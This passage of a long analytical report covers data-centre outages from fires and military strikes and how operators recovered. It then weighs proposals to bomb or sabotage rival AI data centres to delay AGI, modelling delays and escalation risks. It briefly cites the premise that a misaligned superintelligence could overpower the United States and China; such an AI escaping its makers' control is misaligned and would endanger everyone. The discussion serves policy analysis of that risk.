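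Recovery at Daejeon took so long mainly because the government had few other places to run its software. None of the systems had a second site running in parallel, and staff restored all but 16 of them in the damaged centre. Restoring service therefore had to wait for repairs, unlike at Pangyo.

The main permanent loss was G-Drive, which held 858 terabytes of officials' working files and had no backup. Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure* reports that the officials' email also failed, so they used private messaging apps. A ministry source blamed the missing backup on the drive's size. The excuse is weak, because about 45 hard drives of 20 terabytes each could have held a copy.

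The table compares the three fires with the attacks on Amazon and Yandex.

| Site | What stopped | Return of services | Repair of the site | Data never recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg, 2021 | More than 3.6 million websites | In stages over several weeks; no percentages published | One building destroyed, another abandoned | Files whose only backup was on the site; total unknown |
| Pangyo, 2022 | About 32,000 Kakao servers | Messaging in about 10 hours, everything in 127.5 hours | Full power on the fourth day | None reported |
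| Daejeon, 2025 | 709 government systems | 27% after 13 days, 68% after 28, 98% after 49, all after 95 | Main work done in 49 days; closure planned by 2030 | 858 terabytes on G-Drive |
| Amazon, Gulf, 2026 | Two of three Emirati zones; one zone in Bahrain, later the whole region | A day or two for well-prepared customers | Unfinished in mid-November | Data held only in Bahrain or in one Emirati zone |
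| Yandex, 2026 | Two data centres and part of a third | Key services in 15 days, nearly all stored personal files in about 7 weeks | No date given; new equipment could take until April 2027 | 2.84% of cloud customers' data, by Yandex's count |

### Measuring what an outage costs

The length of an outage is a poor measure of its size, because part of the site may be working for most of that time. A better measure is capacity lost, which over T days is u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T, where uₜ is the share of capacity unavailable on day t.

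Suppose two of a region's three equal zones are out for 180 days. Two-thirds of the region is unavailable each day, so the loss is 180 × 2/3, or 120 region-days, equivalent to the whole region being off for 120 days. If engineers restored one of the two zones after 90 days, the loss would be 90 × 2/3 plus 90 × 1/3, or 90 region-days. In either case, a customer who moved to another region within two days would lose at most two days of service.

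An attacker can truthfully report 120 region-days of lost capacity even when most customers lose service for only a couple of days. The mean outage per customer may still be much longer than the median. If 900 of a region's 1,000 customers move within two days and the other 100 wait the full 180 days, the mean outage is almost 20 days, and the 100 who waited account for more than nine-tenths of the total.

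The Daejeon figures are good enough to apply the measure to a real case, counting each system equally. Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709* put the restored share at 27.2 per cent on 9 October. The same newspaper's *National Information Resources Recovery Rate Nears 90%... All First-Grade Systems Fully Restored* put it at 89.0 per cent on 31 October, when every top-grade system was running. Its *Full Restoration of National Information Resources Daejeon Center Systems Completed* reports that only 13 systems were still down by 14 November. Drawing straight lines between these and the other published points gives a loss of about 21 centre-days over the 95-day outage, equivalent to about three weeks with every system off.

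Amazon's two damaged Emirati zones had lost 13 zone-months by mid-September, or about 132 region-days, if neither zone operated in that time. The same calculation isn't possible for Yandex because the company hasn't published how its capacity was divided among its sites.

Automatic outage trackers can record the wrong dates. Pingoru lists the Bahrain incident as resolved on 21 April, after 50 days and 12 hours, although the whole region was down by then. Such a figure needs checking against the date services returned before it is used to compare attacks.

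### How targets adapt

An attacker who strikes the same company again some months later will find its systems arranged differently. Yandex first changed its backup policy, so that Yandex Cloud now backs up every new virtual machine automatically, where customers previously had to switch backups on themselves. Some machines may still go without backups, because customers can turn them off and, according to Life.ru's *«Яндекс» вернул доступ к 97,16% данных в «облаке» после атак на дата-центры*, pay the normal price for them. Backups also need to be kept away from the original data, as Strasbourg's customers found, and Yandex now advises keeping at least one copy separately.

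Yandex also spread out its computers. It opened a new availability zone in 13 days, which one of its managers told Vedomosti normally takes months. In November the company said it was still distributing its cloud across new sites in different regions and would add more, according to the Russian news agency Interfax. It is also placing its three supercomputers at separate sites, so that one attack can no longer reach two of them, as it could at Sasovo. The three work independently, so separating them has little effect on their speed, whereas splitting a single cluster between distant sites would slow it down.

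Some adaptations keep a business going without the data centre. Yandex's taxi drivers learned to take orders by phone and receive addresses by text message, and the company has since prepared three modes of operation for different levels of disruption. In the mode for the worst disruption, the aim is only to find a driver and pass on the order. South Korea now requires government agencies that have a recovery site to hold a realistic exercise at least once a year, following the example of its state nuclear power company, which tests its recovery plan by cutting the power to its own headquarters without warning.

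Companies have also moved the cost of future attacks onto their customers. Yandex added a clause to its user agreement that releases it from liability for drone attacks, although it told the Russian news outlet RBC that many of its services already had such terms. Other Russian operators are buying equipment to protect their sites from drones and expect to raise prices to cover the cost.

Nakanune.ru's *"Яндекс" признал потерю почти 3% данных в Cloud из-за атак на дата-центры* (2026) reports that Russia's digital ministry is working with the defence ministry on protecting data centres, and that the state-controlled telecoms company Rostelecom is already developing underground ones. The governor of the Kuzbass coal region offered disused mines, and the governor of Khanty-Mansi in western Siberia offered land. Kuzbass is about 3,000 kilometres from Moscow, so data centres there would be harder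 to attack but too far away to work as a single system with those in Moscow. Such distant sites would suit backups and AI training better than banking.

Burying or reinforcing a data centre is expensive, and nobody has shown how well it works in a long war. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, argues that reinforced buildings and air defences may not reliably protect a site against sustained attacks by cheap drones. It recommends deciding which kinds of work can safely go in which countries. South Korea's committee wants the government's centre at Gongju to withstand nuclear, biological and chemical attack but to serve mainly as a store for backups. Protecting one store of data costs much less than protecting every building that processes it, and would prevent permanent data loss.

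All this should make a second strike destroy less data than the first. But it may interrupt more services if the first strike used up the spare capacity. Suppose again that a company has six equal data centres running at two-thirds of capacity. If an attack shuts two, the other four have just enough capacity for all the work, so everything runs again after some disruption. If a later attack shuts one more before the company has added sites, a quarter of the work stops, and the outage lasts longer than the one caused by the first, larger attack.

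### Moving into the next outage

A customer that moves too short a distance can be disrupted again. Kong, an American company whose software manages traffic between other companies' programs, ran its Middle East service from Amazon's region in the Emirates. After the first strike it moved everything to Bahrain, and had almost all of it working within 44 hours of its first fault notice, according to Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). Bahrain had lost a zone before the move was complete. On 2 April Kong announced an indefinite outage there too and advised customers to move to Europe, India, Australia or the United States.

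Kong's first move restored service, so a report written in mid-March would have counted the company as recovered, even though its new site in Bahrain was also exposed. Kong didn't say why it chose Bahrain, but a nearby region gives users faster responses, and some customers may have needed their data to stay in the Gulf.

Customers in Bahrain who waited for Amazon's repairs lost the chance to move their systems. On 2 March MongoDB told customers they could move to another region, add machines in one, or wait for Amazon to finish its repairs. By 26 March it was urging everyone in the two regions to move. On 1 April it reported that nobody could move customers' systems out of Bahrain or restore them from backups there.

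### Where the spare room runs out

Customers of a damaged data centre can move their workloads only if there is spare capacity elsewhere. Four days after the first strike on Yandex, the company was still limiting how much extra cloud capacity its customers could take. Yandex Cloud had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026, and the rivals that agreed to accept some of them were also short of servers.

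President Vladimir Putin signed a decree on 2 November that orders every commercial data-centre operator to hold 10 per cent of its capacity in reserve. Vedomosti reports that the reserve is for services on a government list, which must stay available during attacks and internet shutdowns. Customers already occupy nearly 90 per cent of Russia's cloud capacity, according to an industry estimate. If that is right, the reserve would take up almost all the free space. Listed services would then recover faster from the next strike, but other companies would have almost nowhere in Russia to move their systems until operators built more capacity.

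Fear of attack can worsen the shortage by discouraging investment in new capacity. A developer that pauses a project in the Gulf avoids losing the building to drones, but leaves the region without space that customers might have moved into. Building underground also reduces the capacity that a given budget can buy, because it makes an already costly project more expensive, as Tom's Hardware observes of the Emirati plans.

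Some Russian firms are considering data centres abroad. TechRadar cites a cloud executive who has seen more interest in data centres in Kazakhstan, and two industry sources who say certain companies have already begun to move. None of the three named a company or said how much it had moved. Russian law requires companies to keep Russians' personal data in databases inside the country, so a shop could run its website from Kazakhstan but would have to keep its main customer database in Russia, where drones can reach it.

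A government can lift legal limits on where its data is stored faster than it can rebuild a data centre. Ukraine's parliament passed a law allowing state data to move to the cloud a week before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Amazon then shipped portable storage devices to the region, which avoided slow transfers of large archives over the internet, and by June it had helped to move ten petabytes of Ukrainian data out of danger. South Korea plans to ease its rules for most government data, which would move to private clouds, but to keep confidential data in state-controlled centres, so its most sensitive systems will still have the fewest alternative sites.

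## How far strikes could delay or deter an AI programme

Kyiv called its strikes on Yandex retaliation, and any delay to Russian AI may have been incidental. A few American writers have proposed attacking data centres specifically to cause delay, so that a company or rival state cannot build an AI system the writers consider too dangerous. They worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people on a wide variety of tasks, and superintelligence, which would far surpass them. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from a University of Pennsylvania institute and the research organisation RAND, predicts that the race between the United States and China will intensify as AGI comes closer. No government has publicly adopted any of the writers' proposals as policy.

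### Who has proposed strikes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known early proposal for such strikes in *Time* magazine in March 2023. He expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone on Earth, whoever builds it. He therefore wanted governments to agree to stop all large training runs, including those by their own armies, and to track every advanced chip sold. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, the others should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent such training. When critics accused him of calling for nuclear strikes, he replied that he wanted states to enforce a treaty with conventional force and hadn't proposed using nuclear weapons first.

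In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, set out a different scheme. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Under the scheme, a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals would start with espionage, move on to covert sabotage and then open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only if these failed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotage is easy enough that the great powers already live under this threat. They want governments to make the stand-off safer by telling each other how they would respond to particular acts, and by building data centres away from cities.

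Jacob Stokes, a White House official under President Obama, considers a narrower case in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). He asks what the United States should do if China gets close to AGI first. American companies currently lead by some months, but Stokes thinks a surprise Chinese breakthrough is possible.

| Proposal | What would justify force | What comes before bombing | Aim |
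|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | A large training cluster outside a treaty | An international agreement | Stop superintelligence everywhere |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025 | One state's bid to dominate AI | Espionage, covert sabotage, cyberattack | Deter any state from racing ahead |
| Stokes, 2026 | China reaching or nearing AGI first | Diplomacy, espionage, cyberattack | Stop China from getting there first |

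Yudkowsky's rule would bind the states that enforce it, whereas Stokes's rule would let the United States keep building the kind of system it had bombed China for building. China would therefore have little reason to accept Stokes's rule as fair. A strike under any of the three rules would also face the legal objections to preventive attack, which are weakest if the Security Council has authorised the strike.

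### What the CNAS report recommends

Press accounts have made Stokes's report sound more aggressive than it is. Its executive summary recommends that Washington simulate a crisis to work out at what point, and how, it might act against a Chinese AGI project. It also recommends diplomatic channels with China and a better way to track the resources that go into AGI. The summary doesn't mention bombing, although TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presents it as Stokes's advice.

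The report still includes bombing as an option. In passages that TechRadar quotes, Stokes first considers sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack, which he thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He turns last to missiles and bombs, which he says would "carry the most escalation risk". His options include strikes before China has finished building AGI. At an online event after the report came out, he urged the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. This request for planning falls well short of a call to attack, but Chinese officials can't be sure that the United States won't carry out its plans.

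Stokes also wants the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer Chinese AGI. If American spies could copy the finished system, Washington would have less reason to destroy the data centre that runs it. A strike might also cut off the spies' access before they had copied everything they needed.

The published Chinese response came from a newspaper controlled by the Communist Party, not from the government. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* calls talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warns that China won't let the "fantasy" succeed. The editorial argues that extreme ideas could pass from the think tank CNAS into government, because one of its founders, Kurt Campbell, later coordinated White House policy on Asia. That is possible, but one founder's career is weak evidence of American policy in 2026. The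 editorial's stronger argument is that if one country may label another's supercomputers a strategic threat and bomb them, no country's chip plants or power grids are safe.

No public evidence supports TechRadar's claim that Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres knocked American warfighting systems offline. The claim would make bombing look like a proven way to disable military AI.

### How long it takes to regrow lost compute

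The case for any of these strikes depends partly on how long it would delay the programme. Suppose that a country's AI computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, a plausible middle value given that estimates of recent worldwide growth range from a little over twofold to more than threefold. The doubling time, D, is then 12 ÷ log₂2.5, or about 9 months.

If an attack destroys a fraction f of a country's capacity and the rest grows at the old rate, capacity returns to its old level after D × log₂(1/(1−f)), where D is the doubling time. Recovery takes one doubling, or about 9 months, after a 50 per cent loss and 3.3 doublings, or about 30 months, after a 90 per cent loss. The country also stays that far behind its original path, because the new growth curve is the old one shifted later by the recovery time.

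The delays caused by the same damage depend heavily on the growth rate. At 3.3-fold growth a year, they fall to about 7 and 23 months. At 1.5-fold growth, which might be realistic for a country that struggles to import chips, they rise to about 21 and 68 months, roughly three times as long.

The formula assumes that losing half the installed chips also halves the number of new ones. That could happen if earnings from the destroyed machines had been funding expansion, or if the attack also damaged the chip supply. But a strike on data centres leaves chip factories standing, perhaps in another country. If the factories keep delivering the chips planned for 2.5-fold annual growth, they add 1.5 times the original stock in the first year. Spread evenly, these deliveries replace a 50 per cent loss in about 4 months and a 90 per cent loss in about 7.

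Without the strike, the country would by then have had more than its old stock, so the strike also delays its future goals. If a goal needs m times the pre-strike capacity and deliveries keep growing smoothly along their original path, the delay in years is log₂.₅(1 + f/m), where 2.5 is the base of the logarithm.

| Share destroyed | Regrowth in proportion to what survives | Chip output untouched: return to old level | Chip output untouched: delay to a goal needing 2.5 times the old capacity | Chip output untouched: delay to a goal needing 6.25 times the old capacity |
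|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 months | 4 months | 2.4 months | 1.0 month |
| 90% | 30 months | 7 months | 4.0 months | 1.8 months |

The further a country is from the computing capacity it needs, the less the attack delays it, because the fixed number of machines destroyed is a smaller share of a larger total. A country two years from its goal would reach it less than two months late, even after losing nine-tenths of its current machines.

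These short delays are probably too optimistic for the defender, because new chips need buildings with power and cooling, and large electrical equipment such as transformers can take a year or more to arrive. If a country had no spare buildings, it could not use the chips until it built some, and the wait for transformers would determine the delay. If it had nearly finished several new data centres when the attack came, the shorter estimates would be more accurate.

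### Weights, algorithms, staff and further attacks

Both calculations count only chips, but an AI programme also consists of finished models, methods and people. A finished model is a file of numbers called weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one ordinary hard drive. If the owner has a copy elsewhere, the model survives the destruction of the cluster that trained it. The owner still needs chips to run it, though usually far fewer than were needed to train it.

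Better algorithms reduce the number of chips the programme needs. Researchers at Epoch AI, an American research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing power required to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, better algorithms alone would make up for a 50 per cent loss of chips in eight months and a 90 per cent loss in about 27. If the number of chips also grew 2.5-fold a year, the recovery times in the proportional formula would fall from 9 and 30 months to about 4 and 14.

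That combination is too favourable to the defender. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and after a strike they would have fewer chips to run them on. But they would keep what they already knew and have a strong reason to look for ways to use the remaining chips more efficiently.

A strike could delay a programme by depriving it of staff. Workers on a night shift might die in the attack, and experienced engineers might leave the country or refuse to work at a site that could be bombed again. Replacing the chips wouldn't restore what those people knew, such as why the last training run failed. The effect could be large if the programme depends on a few dozen people, but small if it has thousands and publishes much of its work. Being hard to replace doesn't make civilian engineers lawful targets.

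Repeated strikes could extend the delay for as long as the attacker kept them up, but two states that did this to each other would be at war. To keep a rival's capacity constant against 2.5-fold annual growth, the attacker would have to destroy 60 per cent of it every year, since 2.5 × 0.4 = 1. The rival would have a year before each new round to move, hide and defend its data centres.

### A fuller model

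One researcher has built an interactive model of strikes on American and Chinese AI computing and put the code online. The model starts with a forecast of worldwide chip growth and divides the chips between the two countries using Epoch AI's data. The researcher puts China's present share at about 14 per cent and assumes that tighter controls on imports and smuggling will reduce it to 9 per cent by the time of an attack. The assumptions about progress in algorithms come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to take over more and more AI research. The model then calculates how much longer a country would take to reach a superhuman AI researcher or a superintelligence because of the strikes.

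A single strike that destroys between 50 and 90 per cent of a country's current compute delays the programme very little because, as the table above shows, most of the chips it will use don't exist yet. Attacks on chip production cause a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if they come early, before the defender has installed most of the chips it needs. If the attacker hits both production and data centres, the delay shrinks more slowly as the attacks come later. The largest delays come from a campaign that destroys 90 per cent of existing compute and then 90 per cent of whatever the defender adds each month.

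Even that campaign delays superintelligence by at most three years if it begins in the year before the defender would have succeeded. Across all the scenarios, the author suggests treating strikes as a delay of about one to five years. The proportional formula gives 30 months for a 90 per cent loss, which is within that range, but it assumes that new supply falls along with the stock. If strikes hit only data centres, chip output continues, and the model agrees better with the shorter delays.

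The defender can reduce the delay further by taking over private chips and giving them to its leading AI company. In the model, the government hands over 90 per cent of the country's surviving compute, and the company stops serving customers and uses all its compute for research. This nearly cancels the effect of the combined attack on production and data centres. After some smaller attacks, the leading company ends up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

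An attack could leave the leading company with more compute for research if the surviving chips were seized for its use. Suppose the company owns a quarter of the country's compute and spends 37 per cent of that on serving customers, the share the model starts from. Its research then uses about 16 per cent of national compute. If an attack destroys half the national total and the company receives 90 per cent of the rest, it has 45 per cent of the old total for research, almost three times as much as before. On these rough figures, the attack would have to destroy more than about 82 per cent of the country's compute to reduce the amount available for the company's research. In practice, the real gain would be smaller because the seized chips would be scattered over many sites and couldn't all be used for one training run. Banks and hospitals that had been renting the chips would lose access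 to them.

The forecasts depend on two assumptions that nobody can yet test. The first is that AI will soon speed up AI research enough to make hardware less important. If progress continues to depend mainly on chips, strikes would cause longer delays. The second is that the defender pays whatever it takes to rebuild on schedule. The author accepts that private investors might well refuse after seeing a campus worth billions destroyed, but expects a frightened government to pay instead. The model's most reliable finding is therefore that a single strike on data centres causes a shorter delay than the share destroyed suggests, and its estimates in years deserve less confidence.

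### How Iraq responded to Osirak

After an attack, the target state also decides how much effort to put into its programme, and no growth formula can predict that decision. The best-studied case is Iraq's response to Israel's bombing of the Osirak research reactor, near Baghdad, on 7 June 1981. In physical terms the raid succeeded completely, since Israel destroyed the reactor before it had started operating and Iraq never rebuilt it.

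Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who drew on Iraqi sources, reached a less favourable conclusion in 2011. She found that Iraq had no organised nuclear weapons programme before the raid. Some of its leaders and scientists wanted the option of a bomb, but the work had drifted for lack of a clear order and enough money. The reactor was also poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and international inspectors would have been present.

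After the raid, Saddam Hussein released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and set him to work on a secret weapons programme. It used enriched uranium instead of plutonium, so it no longer needed a large reactor that Israel could see. This route was harder and slower, and the programme wasted a lot of money, but by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said that the staff grew from 400 to 7,000 and the budget from $400 million to $10 billion. Those figures are doubtful because former colleagues have disputed many of his claims, but Braut-Hegghammer's account supports the claim that the programme grew.

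Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor closed one route to a bomb and probably made Iraq more determined to find another. Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and that it might have had one with a working reactor. Nobody can rule that out, but the 1991 war and the inspections that followed ended the programme, and Israel couldn't have counted on either when it attacked.

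According to CNAS, AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it isn't the overriding goal for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never become one. If so, an American strike could turn a loosely organised commercial effort into a secret state programme with military priority. That reaction would closely resemble the government seizure of private chips assumed in the strike model.

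Iraq in 1981 had to import its reactor and much of its expertise, while China has large AI companies, its own chip industry and thousands of researchers, so it could respond faster than Iraq did. But a modern AI programme may already be spending nearly as much as it can, which would leave less room for the kind of expansion that followed the Osirak strike. American companies are closer to that limit than Chinese ones, so a strike on the United States might increase AI effort less than a strike on China would, but the military response would probably not be smaller.

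A strike may also make the delay it causes less useful for safety research. To use that time to make AI safer, researchers would need to publish, share methods and accept outside inspection. After an attack, the defender would more likely move its projects into guarded military sites and prioritise systems that could prevent another attack.

### Seeing a forbidden project

A threat to bomb a data centre can work without being carried out if it persuades the rival not to build the dangerous system. For that, the threatening state must be able to tell when the rival has defied the threat. Analysts can use satellite images to spot a large campus under construction and estimate its power supply, but not to tell whether the chips inside are training a superintelligence or running video recommendations. The most important advance might be a better algorithm, which satellite images can't show.

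IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which lists the premises behind deterring superintelligence, predicts that China will follow American AI development closely. It describes China as a capable actor with advanced espionage and says American security would probably not keep it out. Such close monitoring is plausible for companies that have thousands of employees and regularly announce their results, but less so for a small project inside a military site, where a government that feared sabotage would put its most sensitive work.

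CNAS warns that AGI's emergence may be neither discrete nor observable. If there is no clear point at which a useful system becomes a forbidden one, a government could always convince itself that a rival had not yet reached the threshold or had already passed it. CNAS also recommends developing better tracking of AGI's inputs and performance, which suggests that the US government can't yet track them well enough.

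Even good intelligence produces many false alarms when the forbidden act is rare. Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance of running a forbidden project in any year. Its opponent's spies would detect a real project 80 per cent of the time, and would wrongly report one in 10 per cent of the years without one. Out of 1,000 years, 50 would contain a real project and the spies would report 40 of them. The other 950 would produce 95 false reports. Only 40 of the 135 reports, or about 30 per cent, would be true.

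A second report of the same quality from an independent source would raise the probability to about 77 per cent. That might justify a diplomatic protest or even a cyberattack, but a military strike would still carry almost a one-in-four chance of bombing a nuclear power by mistake. Two reports are often less independent than they look, as with the databases that all placed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade at its old address.

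Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered such criticisms in September 2025. They argued that deterrence doesn't need perfect intelligence or an exact red line, because a state that fears sabotage will avoid acts that might provoke it. They also think the alternatives, such as racing ahead and hoping rivals do nothing, are worse. The first argument works best for the lower steps on their escalation ladder. A government may risk corrupting the wrong training run on the basis of one doubtful report, but it would want far better evidence before sending bombers.

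### Whether the threat is believable

A rival will ignore the threat of a strike if it thinks nobody would carry it out. The strike model's author suggests that China would bomb American data centres only if it believed that the United States was about to achieve superintelligence, that Washington would use it to overpower China, and that China could withstand American retaliation. A leader might believe the first and still doubt the others.

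A strike delays a rival's project but doesn't end it, so its benefit is the reduction in the chance that the rival succeeds. For example, a leader might rate the harm from a rival's superintelligence at 100 and its probability at 50 per cent. If a strike would lower that probability to 35 per cent, because the time gained might allow a treaty or let the attacker catch up, the benefit is 15. If the strike also carries a 10 per cent chance of a war with a harm of 300, the expected harm from war is 30, and the leader shouldn't attack. If the leader thinks the rival's success would be as bad as the war, the benefit rises to 45 and attacking looks worthwhile.

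Nobody can measure these harms, but the example shows where people disagree. One premise IAPS lists is that a state could turn a large AI lead into a decisive military advantage, perhaps with entirely new weapons. Another is that a misaligned superintelligence, whose goals its makers had failed to control, might overpower both the United States and China, leaving China no better off than if the Americans had won. A government that accepts these premises has a reason to take grave risks.

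Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, by contrast, argues that AGI would make better and faster decisions than people, but that existing political and military realities would keep it from being as revolutionary as many assume. If policymakers agree, they would have little reason to attack, and preventive conflict over AGI should be unlikely. CNAS likewise holds that AGI wouldn't automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and power at an acceptable cost. This weakens the case for the strikes that Stokes considers, because if China needed years to gain a military advantage from AGI, the United States would have time to respond in other ways.

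The threat is also less mutual than its name suggests. According to the strike model paper, a successful Chinese first strike is almost infeasible, since China would have to hit more targets at a much greater distance. A strike would also damage the chip supply that China's own companies use. The United States is better able to carry out such an attack but has less reason to while it leads in AI. A nuclear power with no large AI industry may be in a stronger bargaining position than China, because it has few data centres to lose in return.

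Threats of cyberattack, which sit lower on the escalation ladder, are more credible than threats of bombing. States already break into each other's networks without starting wars, and a fault in a training run could pass for an accident. Hendrycks and his co-authors can therefore concede that bombing is unlikely and still defend most of their scheme. But cyberattacks may delay a programme for less time, because a company can restart from a checkpoint and repair the weakness that let the intruder in. They also don't deter if the victim never learns that the failure was sabotage.

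### Dispersal

A state that expects an attack can spread its chips over more sites. An attacker that can destroy nine sites removes 90 per cent of the state's compute if the chips are split equally among ten sites, but 9 per cent if they are split equally among 100. Distant chips exchange results more slowly, and each site needs its own power and staff. But companies have already trained models across several data centres, and experiments, customer services and AI systems that do research need less communication between chips than one large training run.

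Yandex could separate its three supercomputers without slowing them much, but splitting up a single frontier cluster would slow its owner's programme even if no attack ever came. The threat of strikes might therefore cause some delay without any being carried out, but it would also make the dispersed programme harder to stop.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because mutual assured AI malfunction requires data centres to stay vulnerable to attack. Nuclear deterrence is most stable when both sides can protect enough of their weapons, for instance in submarines, to retaliate after any attack. If both states bury and disperse their data centres, neither can credibly threaten to stop the other's AI programme. The United States and the Soviet Union did once agree to stay vulnerable, in a 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, but the United States withdrew from it 30 years later.

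Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose remote sites partly to keep civilians out of danger, but such sites would remain visible and within reach of attack. A government would have to accept that exposure in the hope that its rivals did the same. Inspections could help, because a state that can verify what a rival is doing has less need to guess or attack. They would require more trust than the United States and China have now, and states that could agree on inspections might be able to agree on limits on AI directly. CNAS reports that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

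### The risk of nuclear war

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, responded to Stokes's report by warning of "a shooting war between two nuclear armed powers". He called it reckless to strike data centres for what they might do. Stokes says that planners would have to consider the risk of a general war, but he keeps the option of striking open.

A strike large enough to seriously delay an AI programme would be hard to present as limited. According to the model, it would probably have to hit several dozen sites, many of them on the rival's mainland. An early-warning officer who saw that many missiles approaching couldn't tell whether they carried conventional or nuclear warheads. Some might also pass close to air defences, command posts or nuclear forces, and the defender might conclude that the data centres were only the first targets. An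 attack on one or two sites would be less frightening, but by the model's estimates it would cause very little delay.

Announcing the aim in advance could reduce the risk of misunderstanding, which is why Hendrycks and his co-authors want the steps on their ladder to be public, but it would also tell the rival which sites to empty. A rival that understands the aim may still retaliate, because letting the destruction of its most valuable industry go unanswered would invite further strikes. TechRadar asks whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centres. By the reasoning in Stokes's report, China would have at least as good a case as the United States, because the United States is ahead.

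In a 2025 Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development of AGI could make the strategic situation more stable. If she is right, threats meant to slow a rival down could prolong the most dangerous period, when each side is unsure what the other has.

American leaders faced a similar choice in 1963 and 1964, when they considered attacking China's nuclear sites before it had an atomic bomb. The Kennedy administration asked Moscow whether it might cooperate, but Moscow showed no interest. A State Department study in April 1964 concluded that a successful attack would put the sites out of operation for perhaps four or five years, and that a Chinese bomb wouldn't change the balance of power enough to justify attacking. President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack that September, when China still had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.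 China tested its first bomb a month later.
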